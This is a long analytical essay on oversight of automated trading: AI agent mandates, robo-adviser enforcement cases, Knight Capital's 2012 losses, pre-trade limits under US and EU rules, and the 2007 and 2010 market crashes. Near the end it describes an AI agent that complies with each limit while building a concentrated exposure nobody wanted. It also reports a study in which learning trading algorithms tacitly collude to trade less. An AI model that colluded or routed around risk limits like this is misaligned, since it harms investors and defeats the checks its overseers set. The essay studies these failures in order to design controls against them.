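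An AI agent may have no formula that can be broken down to explain its decisions. Mondaq contrasts the 25% limit with an instruction to manage the executive's exposure to her employer "prudently", taking account of tax, her need for cash and her other investments. One agent might sell £50,000 of her £250,000 holding. Another might sell £150,000 because a single company's shares are risky, and a third might wait until the next tax year. A competent human adviser could defend any of these choices, so the executive cannot show that the agent departed from her instruction. Realtid notes that words such as "high risk" cause the same problem, because an agent can interpret them in a way the investor did not intend.

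The agent can write a reason for its trade, but that reason is no more reliable than a language model's account of a loan refusal. FINRA warns that complicated, multi-step tasks can make an agent's results hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version they used and when. Those records show what the agent read and did, but the firm would have to rerun the decision with altered facts, as a lender can, to find out which facts affected the decision.

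A better solution is for the agent to replace the vague "prudently" with a written policy before any trading begins, for example to bring the employer's shares down to 15% over four quarters without exceeding the yearly tax allowance. The client would approve or amend the policy, and ordinary software could check each trade against it. She would lose some of the flexibility that attracted her to an agent, since she would have to decide anything the policy did not foresee.

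### What automated advisers owe their clients

Investors have no equivalent of the adverse action notice. The law requires regulated firms to choose suitable investments, describe their service honestly and keep records, but it rarely entitles a client to the reason for a particular discretionary trade.

In the United States, an investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It must act in each client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's goals, and must disclose its conflicts of interest. A broker that recommends investments to ordinary customers must follow a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American markets and advisers. In 2017 its staff recommended that robo-advisers, firms that manage portfolios with software, tell clients how the algorithm works,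 what it assumes and how much people are involved.

American advisers must also keep written communications about their advice and a memorandum of every order. The memorandum must show the terms, who recommended the trade, who placed it and whether the adviser used its own discretion, but it need not give a reason for the trade. So an adviser could keep every record the rule requires and still be unable to work out why its optimiser moved £132,000.

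The SEC and FINRA say that a firm's obligations stay the same when it uses generative AI to advise retail investors, and Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) concludes that the existing framework also applies to agents. FINRA requires brokers to have a supervisory system suited to their business and suggests that they decide where to place a human in the loop, but it does not specify which trades need approval. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes FINRA's conversations with firms about agents, including some that devise strategies and execute trades with varying levels of human oversight. The article states that it creates no new requirements.

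Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm that gives advice must send a retail client a statement before the trade explaining how the recommendation suits her. She therefore has a reason for each recommendation she approves. A client of a discretionary manager approves a mandate instead, and later receives periodic reports that list the trades and give a general account of their suitability.

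In both services, the firm must assess the client's knowledge, finances, objectives and ability to bear losses. Using an automated system does not reduce its responsibility for this. When the firm switches a client's investments, it must also be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs, which would be hard to do for the optimiser's trade. Under guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), firms that use robo-advice should explain the extent of human involvement, document and test their algorithms, and control changes to them. The AI Act adds little here, because its high-risk list does not include investment advice or portfolio management.

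The United Kingdom kept similar suitability rules after leaving the EU. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to give them information they can understand.

### Three cases against automated advisers

American enforcement cases show what can go wrong when the mandate clients approve does not match what the software does. Two of the SEC's three main cases concern tax-loss harvesting, in which an adviser sells investments that have fallen so that the client can set the losses against taxable gains. If the client buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days, the transaction is a wash sale under American tax law and the client cannot use the loss that year. Wealthfront, a robo-adviser, says it avoids this by buying a fund that follows a different but closely related index and holding it for at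 least 30 days.

From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid trades that might trigger a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), its software did not do this, and an ordinary rebalance could cause a wash sale. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts in its tax-loss harvesting programme. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered breaches of advertising and record-keeping rules. Wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses it harvested from 2014 to 2016, and the firm said in Financial Planning's *SEC takes first aim at robos* that they had reduced the average client's yearly harvest from 5.8% to 5.67%.

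The SEC brought a second case on the same day, against a small firm, Hedgeable. The two cases were its first against robo-advisers. According to the SEC (2018), Hedgeable had advertised its performance using less than 4% of its accounts, which had done better than average, and it paid $80,000.

The case against three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab involved far more money. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) reports that their robo-adviser held 6% to 29.4% of clients' portfolios in cash from March 2015 to November 2018. Schwab charged no advisory fee but required clients to hold pre-set amounts of cash, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022). Its affiliated bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

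Schwab told clients of its robo-adviser that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash in their portfolios. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that Schwab's own analyses showed the cash would make clients earn less in most market conditions while taking the same risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said that the company had set the amount based on how much money it wanted to make. The subsidiaries paid $187 million, of which $135 million was a penalty and the rest was profits and interest.

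Schwab could have explained each trade accurately. If a portfolio with a 10% cash target held 8%, the system would sell investments to restore the target, and "drift" would be the correct reason for the sale, but the client would still have had to ask why the target was 10%.

In the third case, Betterment told clients that it scanned their accounts every day for losses to harvest, then began scanning less often without telling them, according to Seward & Kissel (2023). The SEC (2023) also found an undisclosed programming constraint and two coding errors. Between 2016 and 2019, these problems affected more than 25,000 accounts, which lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 each on average. Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, which would go to the affected clients. All three firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

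Approving each trade would have done little for Betterment's clients, because the problem was trades that were never made. It would have helped Wealthfront's clients only if they remembered what the software had sold in the previous month. In all three cases, someone needed to check that the software and its settings matched the firm's description of them. The SEC faulted Wealthfront for lacking adequate written procedures for this. A tester could run artificial accounts through the system to see whether it avoided wash sales and harvested every loss it should.

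### Agent-run accounts in 2026

Large investment firms are reluctant to let AI decide trades by itself, but several retail brokers now allow it. Robinhood, an American broker with about 29 million customers, began letting customers connect their own AI agents in May 2026. More than 150,000 customers, or about 0.5%, had opened accounts for agents by late September, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Robinhood then added agents powered by OpenAI and Anthropic models to its app for all customers. A customer can ask an agent to buy $200 of Ford shares, or to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold.

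Robinhood lets customers choose between approving each trade before the agent makes it and approving only the agent's mandate. The agent trades from a separate account, and customers can limit how much it trades at a time. Robinhood also notifies them of every trade, but customers who rely on these notifications learn of a mistake only after the money has moved.

Public, eToro, Coinbase and Webull also let customers connect agents. The head of the American business at Moomoo, another broker, estimated that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Moomoo sells the service, so its forecast may be optimistic.

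Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day, but TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes the same number as tool queries, such as requests for a price. That is about 200 a day for each account, which is believable for queries but not for trades.

Early users interviewed for the Wall Street Journal article said that agents took the emotion out of their decisions, and one had turned $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months. The results of a handful of successful traders over such a short period are almost no guide to what a typical customer will earn. The article also cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which AI models, asked for a general investment strategy, recommended concentrated portfolios of highly valued companies that appeared often in the media. These portfolios did not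 seem to beat passive benchmarks.

This finding suggests that a client who gives an agent a broad goal cannot count on getting a diversified portfolio. It applies less to an agent that can only choose funds from an approved list and must keep each near its target weight. If many agents favour the same popular companies, their trades may also affect the wider market.

### What a client gives up by building an agent

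Sweden already has regulated services that let algorithms make investment decisions. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* describes one from the broker Avanza that buys individual shares for clients with at least one million kronor, for 0.55% to 0.85% a year. Its rival Nordnet manages portfolios of exchange-traded funds for 0.50%. Someone who connects a language model to a brokerage account may avoid these fees but loses most of what a regulated manager must provide.

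| | Regulated manager in the EU or UK | Agent the client sets up herself |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | The firm must check that the portfolio fits her finances and goals | Nobody has to check |
| Her interests | The firm must act in her best interests | The AI developer has no such duty under investment law |
| Changes to the system | The firm must control and document them | The developer may change the model, and she must notice the effect |
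| Records | The firm must keep them and send regular reports | The broker records orders, but she must save the agent's instructions and outputs |
| Complaints | She can complain to the firm about how it managed her money, then go to an ombudsman | She can complain about the broker's own service, but not about the agent's judgement |

These protections give the client someone who must assess her needs before investing and answer her complaint afterwards. They do not guarantee a profit, and even a regulated algorithm can make poor investments. In March 2025, ESMA and Sweden's financial regulator warned that public AI tools have no obligation to act in a user's best interest, even when their advice looks personal. In the Swedish regulator's survey, about one in three people in their twenties said they would consider basing decisions about long-term savings on AI advice.

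Agents hosted by a broker do not fit neatly into either column of the table. Robinhood told Roberts that hosting agents is not financial advice, and compared the agents' suggestions to what a customer might hear from a friend or find online. The comparison is better suited to an agent that answers questions than to one that chooses and buys shares overnight, because a friend does not normally have access to the customer's account. Discretionary management of someone else's investments is a regulated activity in the UK, as Mondaq points out, so a British platform that ran a share-buying agent might find Robinhood's argument harder to defend.

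American regulators have not publicly resolved what brokers and AI developers are responsible for when brokers let AI agents trade for retail investors. On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the House of Representatives, wrote to the SEC asking it to clarify these responsibilities, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026). They requested answers by 31 July, but the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply by 13 August.

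## The case for automatic limits on trading

A mandate protects a client only if something enforces it while the system is trading. Supporters of automatic limits argue that fast systems leave no time for a person to judge each order. They want people to set limits in advance on how much a system may buy, at what price and how quickly, and they want software to block any order that exceeds those limits. People can take days to choose a limit that a computer then checks each order against in a fraction of a second.

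Software can enforce a trading limit without any explanation of the reason for a trade. A cap of £50,000 per order works the same way whether the orders come from a fixed formula, a neural network or an AI agent, so a firm can contain the damage from a model that none of its staff fully understands.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault was in an order router, which split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges.

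The New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for retail orders that morning, and Knight had written new router code for it. The code reused a flag (a yes/no setting on an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

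Knight began installing the new code on its eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded the completed trades but did not send that information to the router. A 60/40 rebalancer that loses track of its purchases and repeats them has essentially the same fault.

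Knight had some warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block an order. Its monitoring tool did not display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

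In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

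### The cost of a five-minute diagnosis

Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes works out to about $10 million a minute. At that rate, an engineer who takes five minutes to find the fault before stopping the system adds about $50 million to the loss. These figures are averages, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed its unwanted positions.

Knight's positions grew by about $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Even a limit 100 times higher, at $200 million, would have prevented most of the loss if Knight had connected it to the router. Trading would have stopped after about 80 seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $200 million would be about $14 million.

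Knight's staff could not have approved each trade. The firm's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so if each review took 30 seconds, Knight would have needed about 44,000 reviewers.

### What each control would have caught

| Control | How it works | Likely effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Order size check | Blocks an order above a set value or number of shares | Little, because the trades averaged about 100 shares each |
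| Price check | Blocks an order too far from the market price | None from Knight's own check, which did not cover these orders |
| Cumulative check | Compares the child orders sent with the parent order | Stops each order when it is complete |
| Position or loss limit | Blocks orders that would take the firm past a set exposure, or stops trading after a set loss | Stops trading within seconds or minutes |
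| Turnover cap | Limits the total value traded in a period | Stops trading once the router exceeds its normal volume |
| Message throttle | Limits how many orders, changes and cancellations a system can send | Slows or stops the flood, if the limit applies to each algorithm |
| Staged deployment | Lets new code trade only a few stocks in small amounts at first | Confines the fault to those stocks |
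| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and stops new ones | Ends the trading as soon as someone presses it |
| Exchange circuit breaker | Halts a stock after a large price move | A 10% trigger halts at most the 37 stocks that moved that far |

The order size check is the most familiar of these controls, but it would have done almost nothing because every child order was a normal size. Knight's price check blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the best available price, but it did not cover orders for the exchange's opening auction that were received before the market opened. All 212 orders were in this exempt group. Knight's checks at earlier points in its system could not catch the fault because it arose in the router, after the orders had passed them.

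A message throttle has to suit the system it controls. A broker with a tenth of the market sends huge numbers of orders on an ordinary day, so a single limit for the whole firm might be too high for one faulty server to trigger.

Knight staged its deployment by server. The exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not test the new code on the orders it was meant to handle. Staging would have helped more if Knight had limited the router to, say, five stocks for the first hour.

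A kill switch without an automatic trigger can stop trading only as fast as someone activates it. Knight's staff had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and they tried to repair the router while it was live.

### The American and European rules

The law already required several of these controls when Knight failed. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

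Under the rule, a broker's controls must prevent orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size indicates an error, whether in a single order or across several placed over a short period. The broker must document its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

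Knight went through most of these steps. Its compliance department listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. The case was the first under the rule, and it shows the risk of judging a firm's controls by its paperwork.

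The European rules also cover how a firm builds and tests its algorithms. Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms that use algorithmic trading to have effective systems and risk controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details.

A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before using it. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise its release, with limits on the number of instruments and markets it can trade, the size of its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. The firm must also record who made and who approved every material software change. At Knight, such records might have exposed the missed server.

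During trading, the firm must apply price, value, volume and message limits to its orders. It must also use an execution throttle, which disables a system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. This reverses the usual human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which a system keeps running unless someone intervenes. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. Knight's positions grew by about $12 million every five seconds on average, so alerts cannot replace automatic blocks. The firm must also have a kill switch that works immediately, and must be able to identify the algorithm and trader behind each order.

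Every year the firm must assess its own compliance and validate its algorithms. Its risk function writes a report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

These rules can apply to portfolio rebalancing systems. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists automated decisions to rebalance a portfolio as an example of algorithmic trading. If an algorithm sets an order's price, quantity or timing, the order still counts as algorithmic trading even if a person approves it. An EU investment firm whose system proposes buying £48,000 of shares is engaged in algorithmic trading, even if a portfolio manager releases the order. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, provided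 no algorithm carries out the trade.

### What supervisors have found since 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) assessed how well ten firms that trade with their own money complied with RTS 6, an EU rule on algorithmic trading that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some ran unsophisticated simulations or considered too few market scenarios. Others had not documented who was responsible for each control. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge it. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendor had developed the product.

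According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator required attestations (formal written confirmations) from two firms to make sure they made progress. The review covered trading algorithms in general, so it is only indirect evidence about machine learning. But a compliance officer who struggles to challenge a conventional algorithm is unlikely to do better with a neural network.

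The ESMA briefing followed a European review of pre-trade controls, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had such controls, but their practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA now expects firms to use hard blocks, which a trader cannot override alone or avoid by splitting an order. It also recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader before an order reaches a hard limit. Firms should apply their limits to both parent and child orders, and catch loops by checking the running total of child orders, a check that Knight's router lacked. The ESMA (2026) announcement describes the briefing as non-binding, although RTS 6 is law.

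Firms increasingly use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often without human intervention. The conventional algorithm may be simple and well tested, but it will still execute a bad signal. ESMA therefore advises firms to set limits that account for the full range of possible signals.

The other problem is that a model can change gradually without triggering a required retest. A firm must retest an algorithm after a material change, and ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine learning component. If a firm recalibrates its model every week, each adjustment may be too small to count as material even though the total effect over several months is large. The firm should compare the current model with both last week's version and the last version it fully tested.

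In July 2026 the Bank of England was exploring kill switches for trading to contain AI failures, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). In October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said the pace of AI development had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026).

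### How much explanation the rules require

These rules require far more control than explanation. The American rule requires a broker to describe its risk controls in writing, but not the reasoning behind its trades. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

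A compliance officer might meet this standard by knowing that a neural network forecasts prices from recent trades and that a second program converts the forecasts into orders. She would not have to know why the system bought a particular share. Any explanation goes to the firm and its supervisor, not to the client.

Stopping a system may require only a limited understanding of it, but repairing it requires more. Knight's engineers made things worse because they removed the new code before they knew what was wrong. If they had disconnected the router first, a mistaken diagnosis would have delayed the repair without adding to the losses.

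A machine learning system can be harder to repair than Knight's, whose fault came from one server and an old piece of code. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* reports a warning from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together the world's market regulators, that systems that are difficult to interpret can make it harder to notice unintended behaviour and diagnose its causes. If a neural network starts selling for no obvious reason, its developers may find no single faulty component. Limits would contain the loss, but the firm would have no clear basis for deciding when it was safe to restart.

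### A bad target in a slow rebalancer

Order checks offer much less protection when a system correctly carries out the wrong plan. Suppose a client has £1,000,000, with 60% in shares, and a data error causes a rebalancer to cut its target for shares to 20%. To keep trading costs down, it sells £20,000 of shares a day. Every order is small and correctly priced, and none is a duplicate, since the portfolio is still above its new target.

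If prices stay the same, the system will have sold £400,000 of shares after 20 trading days. If shares then rise by 10% before anyone notices the fault, the client gains £20,000 instead of £60,000. Across 1,000 such portfolios, the shortfall would be £40 million. Different limits would stop the fault at different points.

| Limit | When it stops the selling | Shares sold by then |
|---|---|---|
| No order above £25,000 | Never | £400,000 |
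| Sales of no more than 12% of the portfolio a month | After 6 days | £120,000 |
| Shares must stay between 50% and 70% | After 5 days | £100,000 |
| No change in target of more than 5 points without approval | Before the first sale | £0 |

The best of these limits applies to the target rather than the trades, and it needs to compare each new target with the last one a person approved. If the firm instead compared each target with the previous week's, weekly retraining could lower it by one point at a time, from 60% to 20% in 40 weeks, without exceeding the five-point limit and requiring approval. With the last approved target as the baseline, the sixth weekly cut would require approval.

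Speed matters less here, which weakens the argument for leaving the decision to a machine. A reviewer who took a full day to check the new target would delay £20,000 of trades in a portfolio of £1,000,000. A slow rebalancer needs limits mainly to decide which cases reach a person. That person can check the data and ask whether a 20% target makes sense for this client, which is part of the adviser's duty to choose suitable investments.

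### Objections to relying on limits

Critics say limits catch only the failures someone has anticipated. Knight's history partly supports this. In October 2011, the firm accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The objection is weaker against limits on outcomes. A limit on Knight's total position would have worked even if nobody had foreseen a forgotten function on an eighth server, because it would have responded to the size of the position, whatever the cause. Someone still has to choose what to measure, since a limit on losses will not react to a portfolio that has become much riskier but has not yet lost money. The level matters too. A limit that is too tight will interrupt normal trading so often that traders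 will press for exceptions, and one that is too loose will never act. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control is triggered and use the figures when they review its level.

A system that stops in the middle of a trade can leave its owner with a dangerous position. Suppose a fund plans to buy £50 million of one bank's shares and sell short £50 million of another's, so that a general fall in bank shares will barely affect it. If a kill switch acts after the purchase but before the sale, a 4% fall in both shares will cost the fund £2 million. Knight Capital still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped, because cancelling open orders does not reverse completed trades.

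A turnover cap can cause the same trouble in a falling market. Suppose the volatility fund needs to cut its shares from 62.5% to 40% of its portfolio. With a monthly cap of 12% of the portfolio, it would stop at 50.5%, and its volatility would be about 12.6%, well above its 10% target.

RTS 6 addresses part of this problem by requiring a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions left behind. One option is to let a system that has reached a limit place only orders that reduce its risk. This requires an accurate record of the system's positions, which Knight's router lacked. The firm should take the positions from an independent source, such as the exchange's reports of completed trades. Even so, an unfinished trade is usually less dangerous than a system that is still running out of control. Knight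 was losing $10 million a minute and would have been better off stopping first and dealing with its positions afterwards.

**Staying within every limit.** An AI agent might obey each limit and still build an exposure nobody wanted. Suppose it may put at most 5% of a portfolio into any one company, and it buys 20 companies at 5% each. If each share has a volatility of 30% and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the volatility of the portfolio is:

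30% × √(1/20 + 19/20 × ρ)

The result is about 15% for companies from many industries with a correlation of 0.2, and 27% for 20 chipmakers with a correlation of 0.8. Both portfolios comply with the 5% limit, but the second is nearly twice as risky. An agent told to seek high returns could choose the second portfolio without any fault in its code, because chipmakers had the best recent results.

The firm can respond with limits on the whole portfolio, such as a maximum share for each industry or a maximum loss in a test where all chipmakers fall by 40%. The second portfolio would lose 40% in that test, so a 15% loss limit would stop the agent long before it had bought all 20 companies. The limits should also cover every account the agent controls. Otherwise the agent could hold 5% of the same company in each of several accounts.

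This reply works only if the firm knows which risks the companies share, and correlations measured in calm markets often rise in a crisis. An agent searching for profitable trades may also drift towards risks the limits don't measure, without intending to evade them. A person should therefore look at the whole portfolio regularly, perhaps once a week, and ask whether she would have chosen it. This takes a few minutes for one portfolio and, unlike checking the trades at Knight, can wait until she has time to do it properly.

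## Whether supervising each firm protects the whole market

Someone who reviews a portfolio of 20 chipmakers every week can see that it is too concentrated, but not how many other investors hold the same companies or what their systems will do when chipmaker shares fall. Market regulators mostly check firms one at a time, so they can miss this too.

Supporters of firm-by-firm supervision argue that a market is safe if its firms are well run. Knight Capital's faulty router moved prices in dozens of stocks, so preventing faults at one firm protects investors at others. A fund with little debt can wait out a fall in prices instead of selling. Investors also have different goals, so when some sell, others usually buy. Critics reply that no check on a single firm can show whether those buyers will appear. Many sound systems can together cause a crash if they respond to the same event in the same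 way.

### Two hundred funds with the same rule

Suppose a fund targets 10% volatility and its estimate of market volatility rises from 10% to 20%. The fund cuts its shares from 100% of its assets to 50%, so a $1 billion fund sells $500 million of shares. If 200 funds of that size use the same rule, together they sell $100 billion.

The funds' selling pushes prices down, and the larger price swings raise measured volatility again. If volatility reaches 25%, each fund's target falls to 40%. Leaving aside losses on the shares they still hold, the funds sell another $20 billion. Each of the 200 funds could accurately explain to its investors that volatility had doubled and that it had halved its exposure, but no fund's explanation would mention the other 199.

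Fixed-weight funds trade in the opposite direction, because a 60/40 portfolio buys shares after they fall. But a $1 billion fund buys only $48 million after a 20% fall, so about 2,100 such funds would be needed to absorb $100 billion of sales. If they had a tolerance band of five percentage points, they would buy nothing until shares had fallen by about 18.5%. Whether the market stays orderly depends on how much money follows each rule and how quickly each group trades, and no single fund's records contain that information.

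### The quant losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds lost large sums while the wider stock market moved much less. These funds bought shares that ranked well on measures such as cheapness or recent performance, and sold short those that ranked badly. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's finance chief, quoted in an early paper by Khandani and Lo, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such move would be practically impossible under a bell curve, so the risk models were incomplete.

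Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, tried to reconstruct the week without access to any fund's records. They built five simple portfolios from about 1,500 American companies, each buying the top tenth on a common measure and shorting the bottom tenth. They also simulated a trader who bought shares that had just fallen and sold those that had just risen, holding each position for five minutes. This stood in for market makers, firms that make their living trading with whoever wants to buy or sell.

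The simulations suggest a short burst of selling on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m. The market-making strategy had earned around 0.04% to 0.07% per five-minute trade on most days. It made small losses on 6 and 7 August, then lost an average of 0.19% per trade on 8 August. Khandani and Lo infer that real market makers cut back that day, leaving fewer buyers for the funds that were selling. Prices reversed on 10 August. By the close on 13 August, all five portfolios were within 2% of their values on the morning of 8 August.

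Many funds could not benefit from the recovery because they had borrowed heavily. With leverage of eight to one, a 3% loss on the portfolio becomes a 24% loss for investors, and a manager who then cuts positions misses the rebound. A regulator can limit borrowing at each fund, which supports firm-by-firm supervision. But the borrowing had looked safe because the funds' risk models used data from years when similar funds had not all sold at once.

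The fund losses, prices and trading volumes are well documented. Trading was unusually concentrated in shares at the extremes of the five rankings, which supports the idea that similar portfolios were being sold. The identity and motives of the first seller are unknown, and Khandani and Lo call their account speculative. They suggest that a bank's trading desk may have needed cash after losses on subprime mortgages, or that several managers may have separately reduced their borrowing as a precaution, not realising how many rivals held the same positions. A supervisor reviewing any one of those managers would probably have approved of that precaution.

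Khandani and Lo at first assumed that some insiders knew what had happened. They later thought that even the firms directly involved may not have understood the wider situation.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators, wrote the official account of the flash crash, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. It describes a collapse in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The times and figures below come from extracts in Marron (2010), *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, Mother Jones (2010) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

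| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts net, sell about 2,000 of them |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-Mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but buy only about 200 net |
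| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |

Prices steadied after the pause and then recovered. Meanwhile, the fall had spread to individual shares. TraderPlanet quotes the official finding that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Some trades were at a penny or less, and others were at up to $100,000.

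The selling program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders normally held no more than three or four thousand contracts in total, so they quickly resold what they bought. Their trading raised the volume without adding buyers who would keep the contracts. Under the 9% rule, the 27,000 contracts they traded in those 14 seconds raised the program's sales target by about 2,400 contracts, roughly 12 times their net purchases.

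Better control at one firm would have helped. The mutual fund company sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes in May 2010, but an earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours, using a mix of manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. However, the high-frequency traders were each keeping their own holdings small, as a risk manager would want, and their combined trading added to the fall. The selling rule was simple enough to state in one sentence, so a readable model did not prevent the crash.

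Regulators could reconstruct the order of events from trading records, so this episode is much better documented than August 2007. How much of the crash one program caused is still a matter of judgement. CME, which runs the E-Mini market, objected that the orders were legitimate hedging and made up less than 9% of volume while they were being executed. The staff's own figures also show that other investors sold heavily.

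### Algorithms that learn to trade less

The trading systems of 2007 and 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. Software that learns its own rules might also harm a market without causing a crash, if rival systems learn to hold back instead of competing.

In one example of the incentive, two traders both know that an asset priced at 100 will soon be worth 112, and each unit either of them buys raises the price by 1.

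| | Units each buys | Price paid | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 4 and 4 | 108 | 16 and 16 |
| They hold back | 3 and 3 | 106 | 18 and 18 |
| Only one holds back | 4.5 and 3 | 107.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |

Both firms earn more if they both trade less aggressively, but each could earn even more by trading aggressively while the other holds back. When both hold back, investors who sell to them get 106 instead of 108 for something worth 112, and the price is less informative about the true value.

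Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether software would learn to hold back without being told to. In their main simulations, two algorithms traded against a market maker and other investors. Each algorithm could see the current value of the asset and the previous round's value and price. It kept an estimated value for every order size in every situation and updated that estimate after each trade:

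new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α, the weight on new experience, is 0.01, and ρ, the weight on future profits, is 0.95. The algorithms first tried order sizes at random, then increasingly chose the size with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and continued each session until the strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds.

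The algorithms earned more than competition would have allowed, across a wide range of settings and without communicating. One of the two ways this happened was when prices clearly revealed how much the algorithms had traded. They learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and large ones after a sharp move. If one algorithm placed large orders sooner, a period of fierce competition followed, which made doing so less profitable.

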